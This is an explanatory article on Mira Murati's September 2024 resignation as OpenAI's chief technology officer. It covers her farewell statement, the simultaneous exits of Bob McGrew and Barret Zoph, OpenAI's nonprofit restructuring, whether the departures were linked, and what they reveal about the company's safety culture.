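# Mira Murati's September 2024 statement on leaving OpenAI

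## Who was Mira Murati, and what state was OpenAI in by September 2024?

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from May 2022 to September 2024. On 25 September 2024 she told staff in a note that she was leaving, and posted the note on the social network X. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their exits the same day. Murati gave a personal reason for leaving, and people have argued ever since about whether it was the whole reason. They cite events at OpenAI over the previous ten months and the company's unusual legal structure, which dates from 2019.

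### A nonprofit with a company under it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. Donors had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

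That expectation did not last. By March 2019 the founders had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need billions of dollars to keep up. A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot sell investors a stake. They therefore created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling agreed in advance, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The ceiling for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

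The nonprofit's board governed both bodies. Everyone who invested in the subsidiary or worked for it signed an agreement that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's charter, the published statement of its mission, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Formally, the nonprofit controlled the for-profit business through a managing company it owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

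In practice, this nonprofit control meant that a handful of people, most with no money in the business, could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors. By 2024, Microsoft had put together a $13 billion partnership with OpenAI on those terms. The nonprofit was still in control when Murati resigned, although Altman had told staff that the arrangement would change, probably in 2025.

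### Murati's career at OpenAI

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, before the subsidiary existed, as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. She had studied mechanical engineering at Dartmouth College, worked on the Model X car at Tesla, and then led product and engineering at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality start-up. In a 2023 Fortune interview quoted in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024), she said she was drawn to OpenAI by artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches the full range of human abilities. She had not been sure that anyone would build it, but thought that even getting close would produce incredible things.

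By late 2020 Murati was leading research, product and partnerships. Altman made her chief technology officer in May 2022. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, he credited her with bringing those three functions together for the release of DALL·E, the company's image generator (Altman, 2022). Her predecessor, co-founder Greg Brockman, took the new post of president. ChatGPT came out that November.

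Murati also took charge of safety at some point, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board described her as already leading the company's "research, product, and safety functions". Those who built the models, those who turned them into products and those who checked them for dangers all ultimately answered to her, so disputes between these groups were likely to reach her. She was also a public face of the company, and presented the GPT-4o model in a live webcast in May 2024 while Altman stayed off the stage (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*). The Wall Street Journal reported that she ran much of the company's day-to-day business.

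Murati was not a founder of OpenAI, though some reports of her exit called her one. The names listed in the 2015 founding announcement do not include hers, McGrew's or Zoph's.

### The November 2023 removal, as the public knew it

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Murati interim chief executive. She held the job for about three days and pressed for Altman's return throughout, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of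 the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, Sutskever lost his board seat, and OpenAI promised an independent review under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The law firm that carried out the review reported in March 2024 that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, but that nothing he had done made his removal necessary.

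Murati's own part in this was only partly known. That same month, the New York Times reported that she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and shared her concerns with the directors, a report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024). Through a lawyer, Murati denied going to the board to get him fired. She later told staff that individual directors had contacted her, and that the "feedback" she gave them was nothing she hadn't already told Altman. The two accounts differed on who approached whom and why, but in both she had criticised Altman to the directors who then dismissed him. That was what the public knew when she announced her departure in September 2024. Her sworn testimony, which added much more detail, came out in 2026.

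### Who had already left

Murati's departure was the latest of several senior departures that year. Reuters' *Factbox-OpenAI key personnel changes* gives the dates below, except Jan Leike's, which it omits.

| Date in 2024 | Who | Position at OpenAI | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Andrej Karpathy | Founding member, researcher | Eureka Labs, an education start-up |
| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist | Safe Superintelligence, his own start-up |
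| 14 May | Jan Leike | Co-head, with Sutskever, of a safety team | Anthropic |
| 5 August | John Schulman | Co-founder, researcher | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president | Leave until the end of the year |

Anthropic, where two of the five went, is a rival that former OpenAI leaders founded in 2021.

Reports differ on when Leike resigned. O'Brien (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, published on the day of Murati's announcement, that Leike left "days after" Sutskever. But on the morning of 15 May, Fortune (2024) had quoted Leike's two-word post, "I resigned", and dated it to the day before, straight after Sutskever's announcement. Leike soon publicly criticised the company's priorities.

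Kahn and colleagues reported that Sutskever had not come back to work after Altman's return in November, so he had been absent for about six months when OpenAI announced his departure in May. In the same post, OpenAI (2024) named Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, as the new chief scientist.

Murati's exit prompted news outlets to count OpenAI's remaining founders, and their counts differed. Reuters counted two of eleven, Altman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba. A day later, Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, counted three of eleven. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* gave three of thirteen.

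The counts of two and three differ because Brockman was on leave but had not resigned. Reuters did not count him, and neither had the South China Morning Post in August. Hetzner did, noting the sabbatical, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low* counted him as "technically" still there. Three is the better figure for people still employed at OpenAI, and two for those actively working there.

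The choice between eleven and thirteen founders is easier, because the founding announcement lists eleven: Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, seven other founding members, and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It is unclear where thirteen comes from, since adding the five outside advisers on the same page would give sixteen.

By the count of eleven founders, six were still at OpenAI when 2024 began. By the time Murati resigned, three of the six had left and a fourth was on leave. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) made a similar point in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, using a March 2023 press photograph of Murati, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever at the company's headquarters. Eighteen months later, only Altman was still at work there.

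### The company in September 2024

OpenAI had grown from fewer than 800 employees at the time of the November 2023 removal to close to 1,800 by the following September, by Kahn and colleagues' figures. More than half the staff who received Murati's note had not been there when she was interim chief executive. OpenAI had once recruited mainly from AI research, but many of the newcomers came from large technology companies or ordinary start-ups and worked in areas such as product management and sales. One insider told the reporters that there was now less talk about research and more about products. In June the company had also hired its first chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and a chief product officer, Kevin Weil. Turnover across the whole staff was low, as Sherwood News pointed out, and the losses were mainly among senior leaders and the longest-serving employees.

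OpenAI's products were doing well. On 12 September OpenAI (2024) released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering, trying different approaches and catching its own mistakes. The gain was largest in mathematics and coding. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the new reasoning model solved 83%. The preview could not browse the web or take in files, and subscribers could at first send it only 30 messages a week, a limit OpenAI raised within days.

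On 24 September, the day before Murati's statement, OpenAI announced that it was opening Advanced Voice, a feature for spoken conversation with ChatGPT, to all Plus and Team subscribers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*, the feature was not yet available in the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other European countries. Murati had demonstrated GPT-4o's voice abilities in the May webcast.

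OpenAI's subscriptions brought in billions of dollars a year, but it was reportedly also losing billions because of what it spent on staff and on the computing power to train and run its models. It was therefore raising money. Brice put the round at $6.5 billion, at a reported valuation of $150 billion, with Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and the venture firm Thrive Capital among the reported backers. Kahn and colleagues wrote that the round could reach $7 billion. The talks were still going on when Murati posted her note on 25 September, a week before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

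## What did the statement say, and what happened on the day?

Murati's statement is a letter of just over 300 words to colleagues, which was also public on X. Only one sentence gives a reason for leaving. Neowin published the full text, along with what Altman, McGrew and Zoph wrote that day.

### The text

Murati began by saying that "after much reflection" she had made "the difficult decision to leave OpenAI". She called her six and a half years with the team an extraordinary privilege. She then thanked "Sam and Greg" for trusting her to lead the technical organisation and for supporting her over the years. Greg Brockman had been on leave since August. Murati had questioned the leadership of Sam Altman, the chief executive, less than a year earlier, but her thanks gave no hint of this. She named no one else and promised to thank many other people in the coming days.

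She wrote that there is never an ideal time to leave a place one cherishes, "yet this moment feels right". To explain the timing, she pointed to the two products OpenAI had just released, o1 and the "speech-to-speech" feature that the company marketed as Advanced Voice. She said they began "a new era in interaction and intelligence", presumably meaning voice by "interaction" and o1 by "intelligence". She also wrote that the staff had not only built smarter models but had "fundamentally changed how AI systems learn and reason through complex problems", a grand description of o1 that does identify what was new about it.

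The next sentence is about safety: "We brought safety research from the theoretical realm into practical applications". Murati wrote that this made models "more robust, aligned, and steerable than ever before". Roughly, a robust model behaves reliably even when someone tries to make it fail, an aligned one does what people intend, and a steerable one follows directions about how to behave. Murati mentioned safety only here in the letter, as one of the team's achievements, and named no specific research or unsolved problems. Several researchers who had quit over safety that year would have disputed her description.

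After praising the staff for putting OpenAI "at the pinnacle of AI innovation", Murati said she was leaving "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". She did not say what she meant to explore, and the phrase could describe a sabbatical or a return to research as well as a new business. By the time Kahn and Goldman (2026) published *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, she was co-founder and chief executive of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Zoph was also a co-founder until January 2026. Her plans in September 2024 may have been much vaguer than starting a company.

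Murati was not leaving immediately, and wrote that her main task "for now" was to ensure "a smooth transition, maintaining the momentum we've built". She told staff that she might no longer be "in the trenches" with them but would "still be rooting for you all". She ended by expressing gratitude for friendships, triumphs and, "most importantly, the challenges overcome together", which she did not specify.

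### What Murati left out

The letter contains no complaint, whether about Altman, the company's direction or its handling of safety. Murati did not mention the restructuring or the nonprofit, and she named no successor, leaving date or next employer. She also did not use the words "mission" or "AGI", both of which Altman used in his own letter that evening.

Murati probably left her exit date and successor out of the statement because nobody had settled them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI discusses giving Sam Altman 7% stake in for-profit shift*, she did not yet have an exit date and was still talking to OpenAI's leaders about who would replace her, and when. A person close to her said in The Washington Post's *OpenAI Rocked by Executive Exits in Midst of Fundraising Effort* (2024) that she was still discussing the details of her departure.

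The lack of complaint in the letter is harder to interpret, because Murati could have written it whether or not she had grievances. Senior people rarely criticise an employer in a farewell letter, and she was still negotiating the terms of her exit, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. McGrew and Zoph wrote just as warmly. OpenAI had also not published its restructuring plans, and an executive was unlikely to disclose them in a letter she was about to post online.

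Readers drew conclusions mostly from the circumstances of the departure. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the departure statements "very pleasant" but saw signs that Murati's exit was not amicable: she had given Altman only a few hours' notice and had hired her own public relations advisers. The newsletter also recalled earlier reports that she had complained about Altman to the board. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* cited a March New York Times report that she had played a "pivotal role" in Altman's firing, and her response that the old board was trying to "scapegoat" her. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took the loss of so many senior people as a warning about OpenAI's $150 billion valuation. He wrote in a post quoted by Hetzner that investors "should be asking what is going on".

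The short notice is the strongest evidence here, because Altman confirmed it himself. It shows that Murati did not want him to know sooner. That is consistent with a bad relationship, but also with the fear of leaks that Altman later gave as one of her reasons. The public relations advisers are weaker evidence, because an executive who expects to be in the news might hire some even when leaving on good terms. Transformer said that nobody really knew what had driven the departures.

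### From morning to evening

On the morning of Wednesday 25 September, Murati told Altman that she was leaving. The only source for this is Altman's letter that evening, in which he gave no hour. Murati then wrote to staff and posted her letter on X. The news was public by 4:29 p.m. Eastern time (1:29 p.m. in San Francisco), when Brice's report for Fortune first appeared, and Altman had by then known for a few hours at most.

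Altman replied to her post with a short message thanking her for what she had helped to build. He expressed "personal gratitude" for her "support and love during all the hard times" and said he was excited for what she would do next. He said he would share more about the transition soon, but for the moment wanted "to just feel thanks". He did not mention that he had learned only that morning that she was leaving, or that two other executives were leaving too.

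Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) reported the same day that OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control of its business. The exact hour of publication is uncertain, but the version carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star mentions Murati's announcement and neither McGrew nor Zoph, so Reuters probably finished that text between her letter and Altman's long one. Within hours of reading Murati's farewell, which did not mention the company's structure, staff could therefore read about a plan to overhaul it.

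Altman's long letter came next. He posted it on X shortly after 5 p.m. Pacific time, according to Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*. McGrew and Zoph published their letters around the same time, though it is unclear who went first. Maginative's (2024) copies of all three posts carry the next day's date, 26 September, probably because 5 p.m. in San Francisco is midnight in universal time.

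In the letter, Altman invited staff to a gathering at 5:30 that evening to show appreciation for Murati, McGrew and Zoph, who would be there with McGrew's successor, Mark Chen. He promised a company-wide meeting the next day, where he and Murati could take questions.

### The reasons McGrew and Zoph gave

McGrew wrote that it was time for him "to take a break", but did not say what he would do afterwards. He had joined in January 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and he recalled the research team's work from its early results in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to ChatGPT. He wrote that there was "no better capstone" to his work than o1. Unlike Murati, he gave details of the handover. Chen would lead research alongside Pachocki, the chief scientist, and McGrew would stay for two months to help. He and Altman had therefore agreed on a successor before he posted the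 letter.

Zoph said leaving was "a personal decision based on how I want to evolve the next phase" of his career, and that it felt like a natural point to look for opportunities outside OpenAI. He had joined shortly before ChatGPT came out and had built the post-training team with John Schulman and others. Post-training is the work of making a model follow instructions and hold a useful conversation after it has learned from a huge body of text. Zoph thanked Altman and Brockman for their support and McGrew for being an excellent manager, and said he was "very optimistic" about the company.

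Neither man mentioned Murati, safety or the restructuring, and she had not mentioned either of them. By their own accounts, one was tired after nearly eight years and the other wanted a change.

### Altman's explanation

Altman wrote that the three had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably". Checking that account requires evidence from outside the letters. Altman said OpenAI had combined the announcements because, given when Murati had decided to go, it "made sense to now do this all at once", so that all three could work together on the handover to the next group of leaders. Chen had long been the intended successor to McGrew "someday", he wrote, but it was "happening sooner than we thought".

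Altman did not try to make Murati's exit look routine. Changes of leadership are natural in a company that grows so fast, he wrote, but he would not "pretend it's natural for this one to be so abrupt". He then passed on three reasons that she had given him for the abruptness, and told staff that they made sense to him:

- There is never a good time to leave.
- Anything less abrupt would have leaked.
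- She wanted to go while OpenAI was "in an upswing".

These are Altman's paraphrases, but two of them have a basis in Murati's own letter. She also wrote that there is never an ideal time, and she linked her sense that the moment was right to the success of the latest releases. The worry about leaks appears only in Altman's version. Axios reported that Murati's representative declined to add anything to her statement, so she neither confirmed nor denied this worry that day.

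The first reason explains why she might leave in September as well as in any other month, but not how much warning she gave. The fear of a leak explains why staff and the public heard on the same day. It explains less well when she told Altman, who was raising billions of dollars and had no obvious motive to leak the news. Still, he could not have planned a succession alone, and anyone he consulted could have leaked it.

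OpenAI's products were on an upswing, but the date was awkward for its fundraising. Some fundraising documents let investors withdraw if something seriously damaging happens to the company before the deal closes, and the Reuters report in TechCentral noted that OpenAI's round was still open. It was unclear whether the exits could affect it. The next day, The Information asked whether prospective investors had known about the departures. According to Transformer, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling investors that the round would close the following week, so Murati might have waited until then if she had been thinking only of OpenAI's convenience.

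### Who took over

OpenAI did not name a new chief technology officer that day. Altman instead listed six people who would report to him directly.

| Who | Role after 25 September 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Chen | Senior vice president of research | Succeeded McGrew; previously head of frontiers research |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | In the post since May; now led research in partnership with Chen |
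| Josh Achiam | Head of mission alignment | A new role |
| Matt Knight | Chief information security officer | Already doing the job, by Altman's account "for a long time" |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer | Continued to lead the Applied team, which builds the products, with Srinivas Narayanan |
| Srinivas Narayanan | Co-leader of the Applied team | Continued in the role |

Only Chen and Achiam took on substantially different work. Altman described Achiam's job as working across the company to get everything right for the mission, including the culture. Altman did not name anyone to run post-training in Zoph's place, and Zoph wrote only that the team had many talented leaders.

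The larger change was in Altman's own job. He wrote that for about a year he had spent most of his time on the non-technical parts of OpenAI, and would now spend most of it on the technical and product parts. Research and product had both reported to Murati, and their heads now reported to him. He credited Murati with building "a strong bench of leaders" over the past year, which suggests the company could manage without a direct replacement.

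### How staff reacted

Bloomberg reported that Murati's announcement shocked many employees. Several of them responded with a "WTF" emoji on the company's Slack, according to one unnamed person. Their shock is easy to believe, since Altman had learned the news only that morning. The Information described the three departures as "abrupt news" to staff. OpenAI declined to comment beyond what Altman had posted.

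On the Friday, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba posted a farewell to all three. He wrote that their leaving had made him think of parents in the Middle Ages, when "6 out of 8 children would die prematurely" and the parents had to find joy in the two who lived. In The Information, Nick Wingfield called the metaphor puzzling and pointed out that none of the three was dead. Zaremba was also franker about Altman, the chief executive, than anyone who was leaving had been, writing that Altman had created an incredible organisation "despite all his shortcomings and mistakes".

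## Were the three departures linked to each other or to the restructuring?

Altman denied both links, and nothing revealed since proves him wrong. McGrew and Zoph later acted as if they had no quarrel with OpenAI. Murati's case is less clear because she had criticised Altman's leadership and soon built a rival company, but she does not seem to have ever given the restructuring as a reason for leaving. People suspected a connection mainly because Reuters reported the restructuring so soon after her statement.

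### The Reuters report and what became of the plan

According to Reuters, OpenAI was working on a plan to turn its core business into a for-profit benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control. The nonprofit would continue to exist and own a minority stake. Altman would receive shares for the first time, and OpenAI would try to remove the cap on investors' returns. The reorganised company could be worth $150 billion. Reuters' unnamed sources said lawyers and shareholders were still working out the details and the timing was uncertain. The nonprofit's nine directors had to approve any change, and a source quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI looks to shift away from nonprofit roots* said the directors had not made a final decision.

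The Reuters report was out by 6:05 p.m. Eastern time, when Semafor's *OpenAI to restructure as for-profit, giving Sam Altman equity stake* (2024) summarised it. That was little more than an hour and a half after Fortune's first story on Murati's exit. Journalists usually need longer than that to put together an exclusive from several anonymous sources, so Reuters had probably started work before her announcement. Reuters may have published sooner because of her news, but the close timing is weak evidence of why she left.

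Gizmodo's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Leaves as Company Restructures to Become For-Profit* wrongly reported that the restructuring would give Altman "$150 billion in equity". That figure was the possible value of the whole company, and Reuters had written that the size of Altman's share was unclear. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing 7%, which would have been worth about $10.5 billion. Altman told staff the next day that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to a CNBC report cited in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not discussed specific figures or decided anything. Reuters' statement that Altman "will" receive equity was therefore also firmer than the board's position.

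A week after the departures, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, slightly more than the figure in the earlier reports. The investors protected themselves in case the restructuring failed. Their money would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years, according to documents seen by the New York Times and described in *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company* (2024).

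OpenAI first publicly confirmed the plan on 27 December 2024, as Hays (2024) reported in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*. The new company would probably be a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would lose control. OpenAI said that investors putting in large sums "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

Reuters had described the 2024 plan correctly, but OpenAI never carried out its most controversial part in that form. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. When OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors.

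### Altman's denial

On Thursday 26 September, the day after the announcements, Altman spoke at Italian Tech Week in Turin. He denied suggestions that the departures were related to a restructuring, saying, "That's totally not true." He added that most of what he had seen was "also just totally wrong", without saying which parts. By his account, the exits were "just about people being ready for new chapters of their lives" and about a new generation of leaders. He acknowledged that OpenAI was considering a restructuring, and The Hill quoted him as saying that the board had been thinking about it "for almost a year, independently".

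If the board had been discussing the restructuring for that long, the three exits cannot have prompted it. But the plan could still have contributed to someone's decision to leave, and Altman's denial of this was a claim about other people's motives. He had learned of Murati's decision only the day before, and he had an interest in making the departures look harmless because he was trying to close a funding round. Still, he made the denial publicly and without qualification, and none of the three appears to have contradicted it in the two years since.

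### How others read the exits

Some of the coverage treated Murati's resignation and the restructuring as separate stories. Semafor introduced the resignation with the word "separately", and Gizmodo correctly wrote that it was not clear whether the two were connected. Axios' *OpenAI is facing an executive exodus* had a dramatic headline but offered no theory about the cause.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which combines a nonprofit foundation with the company behind the Firefox browser, was much more definite. In a statement quoted by ABC News, he called the departures a "principled staff exodus" and further evidence that OpenAI's real aim was profit. The word "principled" suits Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety when he left in May, but it is hard to apply to Zoph, who had just told colleagues he was very optimistic about the company.

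Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention*, called Murati's resignation "the end of an era" and focused more on its consequences than its causes. They pointed out that many of OpenAI's leaders had joined from large technology companies after Altman's removal in November 2023, and that investors would probably prefer leaders with no link to "a coup against the boss". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Hill that the new structure, the turnover and the closure of a safety team pointed "at least circumstantially" towards faster and riskier research. All of this could be true even if none of the three left because of the restructuring.

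People also disagreed about how much Murati's exit mattered. One commenter in an online forum thought she was competent but not critical to OpenAI, and that losing her mattered less than losing Sutskever or Brockman. A former employee quoted by Meyer and Goldman seemed to agree, saying that OpenAI was "a different company" without Sutskever and "a very different company" without Brockman. These views understate Murati's part in running the company day to day, though they may be fair about who had shaped its research and early character.

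### A protest against the restructuring?

People who resign over a decision usually say so, either immediately or later. Leike did so within days, but Murati, McGrew and Zoph did not, and none of the three is known to have blamed the restructuring since.

The dates are compatible with a protest. Altman had told staff by 13 September that the company's structure would change, as Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change*. An executive who disliked the idea could have decided to leave in the next twelve days. But if the board had been considering the change for almost a year, the most senior executives had probably known about it for longer than the rest of the staff, which would make the timing much weaker evidence of a protest.

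McGrew explained his decision in more detail in a December 2024 interview for the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) has a translated transcript. He said that after eight years he had done most of what he came to OpenAI to do. He said he chose to announce his exit just after the release of the o1 preview because the model completed a research programme that also covered pre-training and combining text with images and sound. He added that the job had been hard and that he wanted to hand the remaining problems to people who were excited about them. This account agrees with his farewell letter.

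He had also been through an earlier change of structure. In TubeGraph's summary of the same interview, he describes the creation of the for-profit business as controversial among staff but necessary to raise money. He gave no sign of opposing the removal of the nonprofit's control, though he could have done so despite accepting the earlier change, since removing that control is a bigger step than putting a company under a nonprofit.

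Zoph does not seem to have explained his 2024 exit any further. He returned to OpenAI in January 2026, three months after it completed the restructuring, so it is unlikely that he left in protest.

The best argument that any of the three left in protest concerns Murati. In June 2026 she gave an interview to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) describes as her first public appearance in 18 months. She argued that people pay too much attention to the character of AI leaders and too little to checks and balances, and that decision-making "should not hinge on one person". In September 2024 the nonprofit's board was the main formal check on Altman, and OpenAI was planning to remove the board's control.

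Murati did not make that connection herself. She had seen the board use its power in November 2023, and in the same interview she called its decision "potentially catastrophic for the company". Her own start-up is a business that has raised billions from investors. She could have wanted OpenAI to keep its promises while building a more conventional company herself without being inconsistent, but nobody has produced evidence that she left over those promises.

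### A coordinated exit?

If the three had planned to leave together, they would have known about each other's decisions and probably chosen the date together. They might also have agreed on what to do next. Of these signs, only the shared date was visible in September 2024, and Altman had already explained it in his letter to staff. If he did combine the announcements himself, the date is no evidence of a joint plan.

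McGrew's next few months do not look like part of a joint plan. He was chief research officer until November, according to the description of Unsupervised Learning's *Former Chief Research Officer of OpenAI Bob McGrew* (2024). A month later he was talking to founders of robotics companies and said he was in no hurry to choose his next job. He had spent two years exploring before he joined OpenAI and expected to do something similar.

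In February 2025 Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab, with herself as chief executive and Zoph as chief technology officer, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup*. The company had about 30 employees, several of them from OpenAI, and McGrew reportedly became an adviser. In hindsight, it could easily look as if the group had left OpenAI in order to regroup elsewhere.

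John Schulman's career shows why that inference is weak. He was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, but he had left OpenAI in August 2024, seven weeks before Murati, and spent about half a year at Anthropic before joining her company. His role there does not show that he and Murati had planned the company that August. Murati knew both Schulman and Zoph from OpenAI, so they were obvious choices when she was looking for experienced people, whether or not she had discussed a company with them before leaving. She and Zoph may have talked about it in September 2024, but their later partnership does not prove that they did.

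That partnership ended badly after less than a year. On 14 January 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman reported the two companies' differing accounts of the move. Murati told her staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Simo told her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Zoph did not comment on the record.

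WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) reported in June that Zoph had left OpenAI a second time. In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* listed him, Josh Achiam and Kevin Weil among the leaders who had left that year. Achiam and Weil were two of the six people Altman had named as his direct reports on the night of Murati's exit. Senior people at these companies change jobs often enough that three resignations in one day need not have a common cause.

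### A wish to start a company?

In June 2026, Murati said that she and her colleagues had been working on Thinking Machines "for the past year and a half". If that is roughly accurate, they started around December 2024, two or three months after her statement on leaving OpenAI.

Chang asked Murati whether she had been running towards something or away from something when she left. According to the transcript in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), Murati answered that she was "most definitely" running towards something, "once I figured out what the thing was". This most naturally means that she left before she knew what she wanted to build, in which case a specific company cannot have been her reason. It could also mean that she worked it out while still at OpenAI and then resigned.

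Her next remarks give some support to the second reading. She told Chang that she was grateful for her time at OpenAI but "eventually" had a very strong view of her own about how people ought to develop AI. Thinking Machines set out to build systems that work with people, rather than focusing only on fully autonomous ones. Its "interaction models" take in sound, text and video continuously, so a user can interrupt them as in ordinary conversation. Her farewell letter had singled out OpenAI's speech feature, so she was evidently already interested in what became her company's main bet, even if she had no company yet.

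Her answer also calls for some caution, because she was on stage as the chief executive of a start-up with a product to promote, and few people in that position would say that they had been running away. The company has since become a serious competitor. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and in July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the company's first model with weights that anyone can download. In 2026 it was in talks to raise at least another $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That success makes it easy to describe her exit in hindsight as the first step towards it.

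### A conflict with Altman?

A bad relationship with Altman might explain why Murati told him only on the morning she announced her exit, which an ambition to build something new does not. There had certainly been friction between them. The board had "in part seized upon" Murati's criticism when it dismissed Altman, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2024), and she criticised his management in testimony shown in court in 2026. In the June interview she said "I stand by that" about the feedback she gave the directors. When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati replied that everyone should have the information to decide such things for themselves, an answer one would not expect her to give about a former boss she trusted.

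If the old dispute was the reason Murati left, it is unclear why she did so in September and not in the spring, when Sutskever and Leike left. She had pressed for Altman's return in November 2023 and then worked for him for another ten months. There may have been newer disagreements. For example, Kahn and colleagues reported that some staff thought OpenAI had released o1 too early, but Murati presented the model as a triumph in her letter.

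Some people suspected that Altman had pushed Murati out. He may have had a motive, since Meyer and Goldman remarked that investors wanted a leadership untouched by his removal in November 2023. But a chief executive who plans to remove his deputy normally has a successor and a leaving date ready, and OpenAI had neither. He would also be unlikely to do it in the last days of a funding round and then tell the whole company how abrupt it was. More plausibly, Murati had been losing influence for some time, or expected to, and decided to leave before anyone asked her to. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

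There is no sign that McGrew or Zoph had a conflict with Altman. Such a conflict probably contributed to Murati's departure, along with her wish to develop AI in her own way. The two motives may have been hard to separate, since strong views about how to build AI and doubts about Altman would both be reasons to want her own company.

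## What does her exit show about safety culture at OpenAI?

On its own, Murati's exit shows very little about safety culture at OpenAI, meaning how much weight the company gives in practice to preventing harm. She never said that she resigned over safety. Her later sworn testimony is more useful, because in it she said that Altman wrongly told her a new model did not need an internal safety review. But she also said that her complaints about him were about management, so citing her as a safety whistleblower goes beyond what she said.

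### People who did cite safety

Jan Leike resigned on 14 May 2024 and explained why on X three days later. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, and that they had reached a breaking point. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. He wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company disbanded the team that week.

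Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, announced his exit in October 2024, four weeks after Murati, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. His public explanation was much milder. He wrote in his newsletter that he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either, but he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

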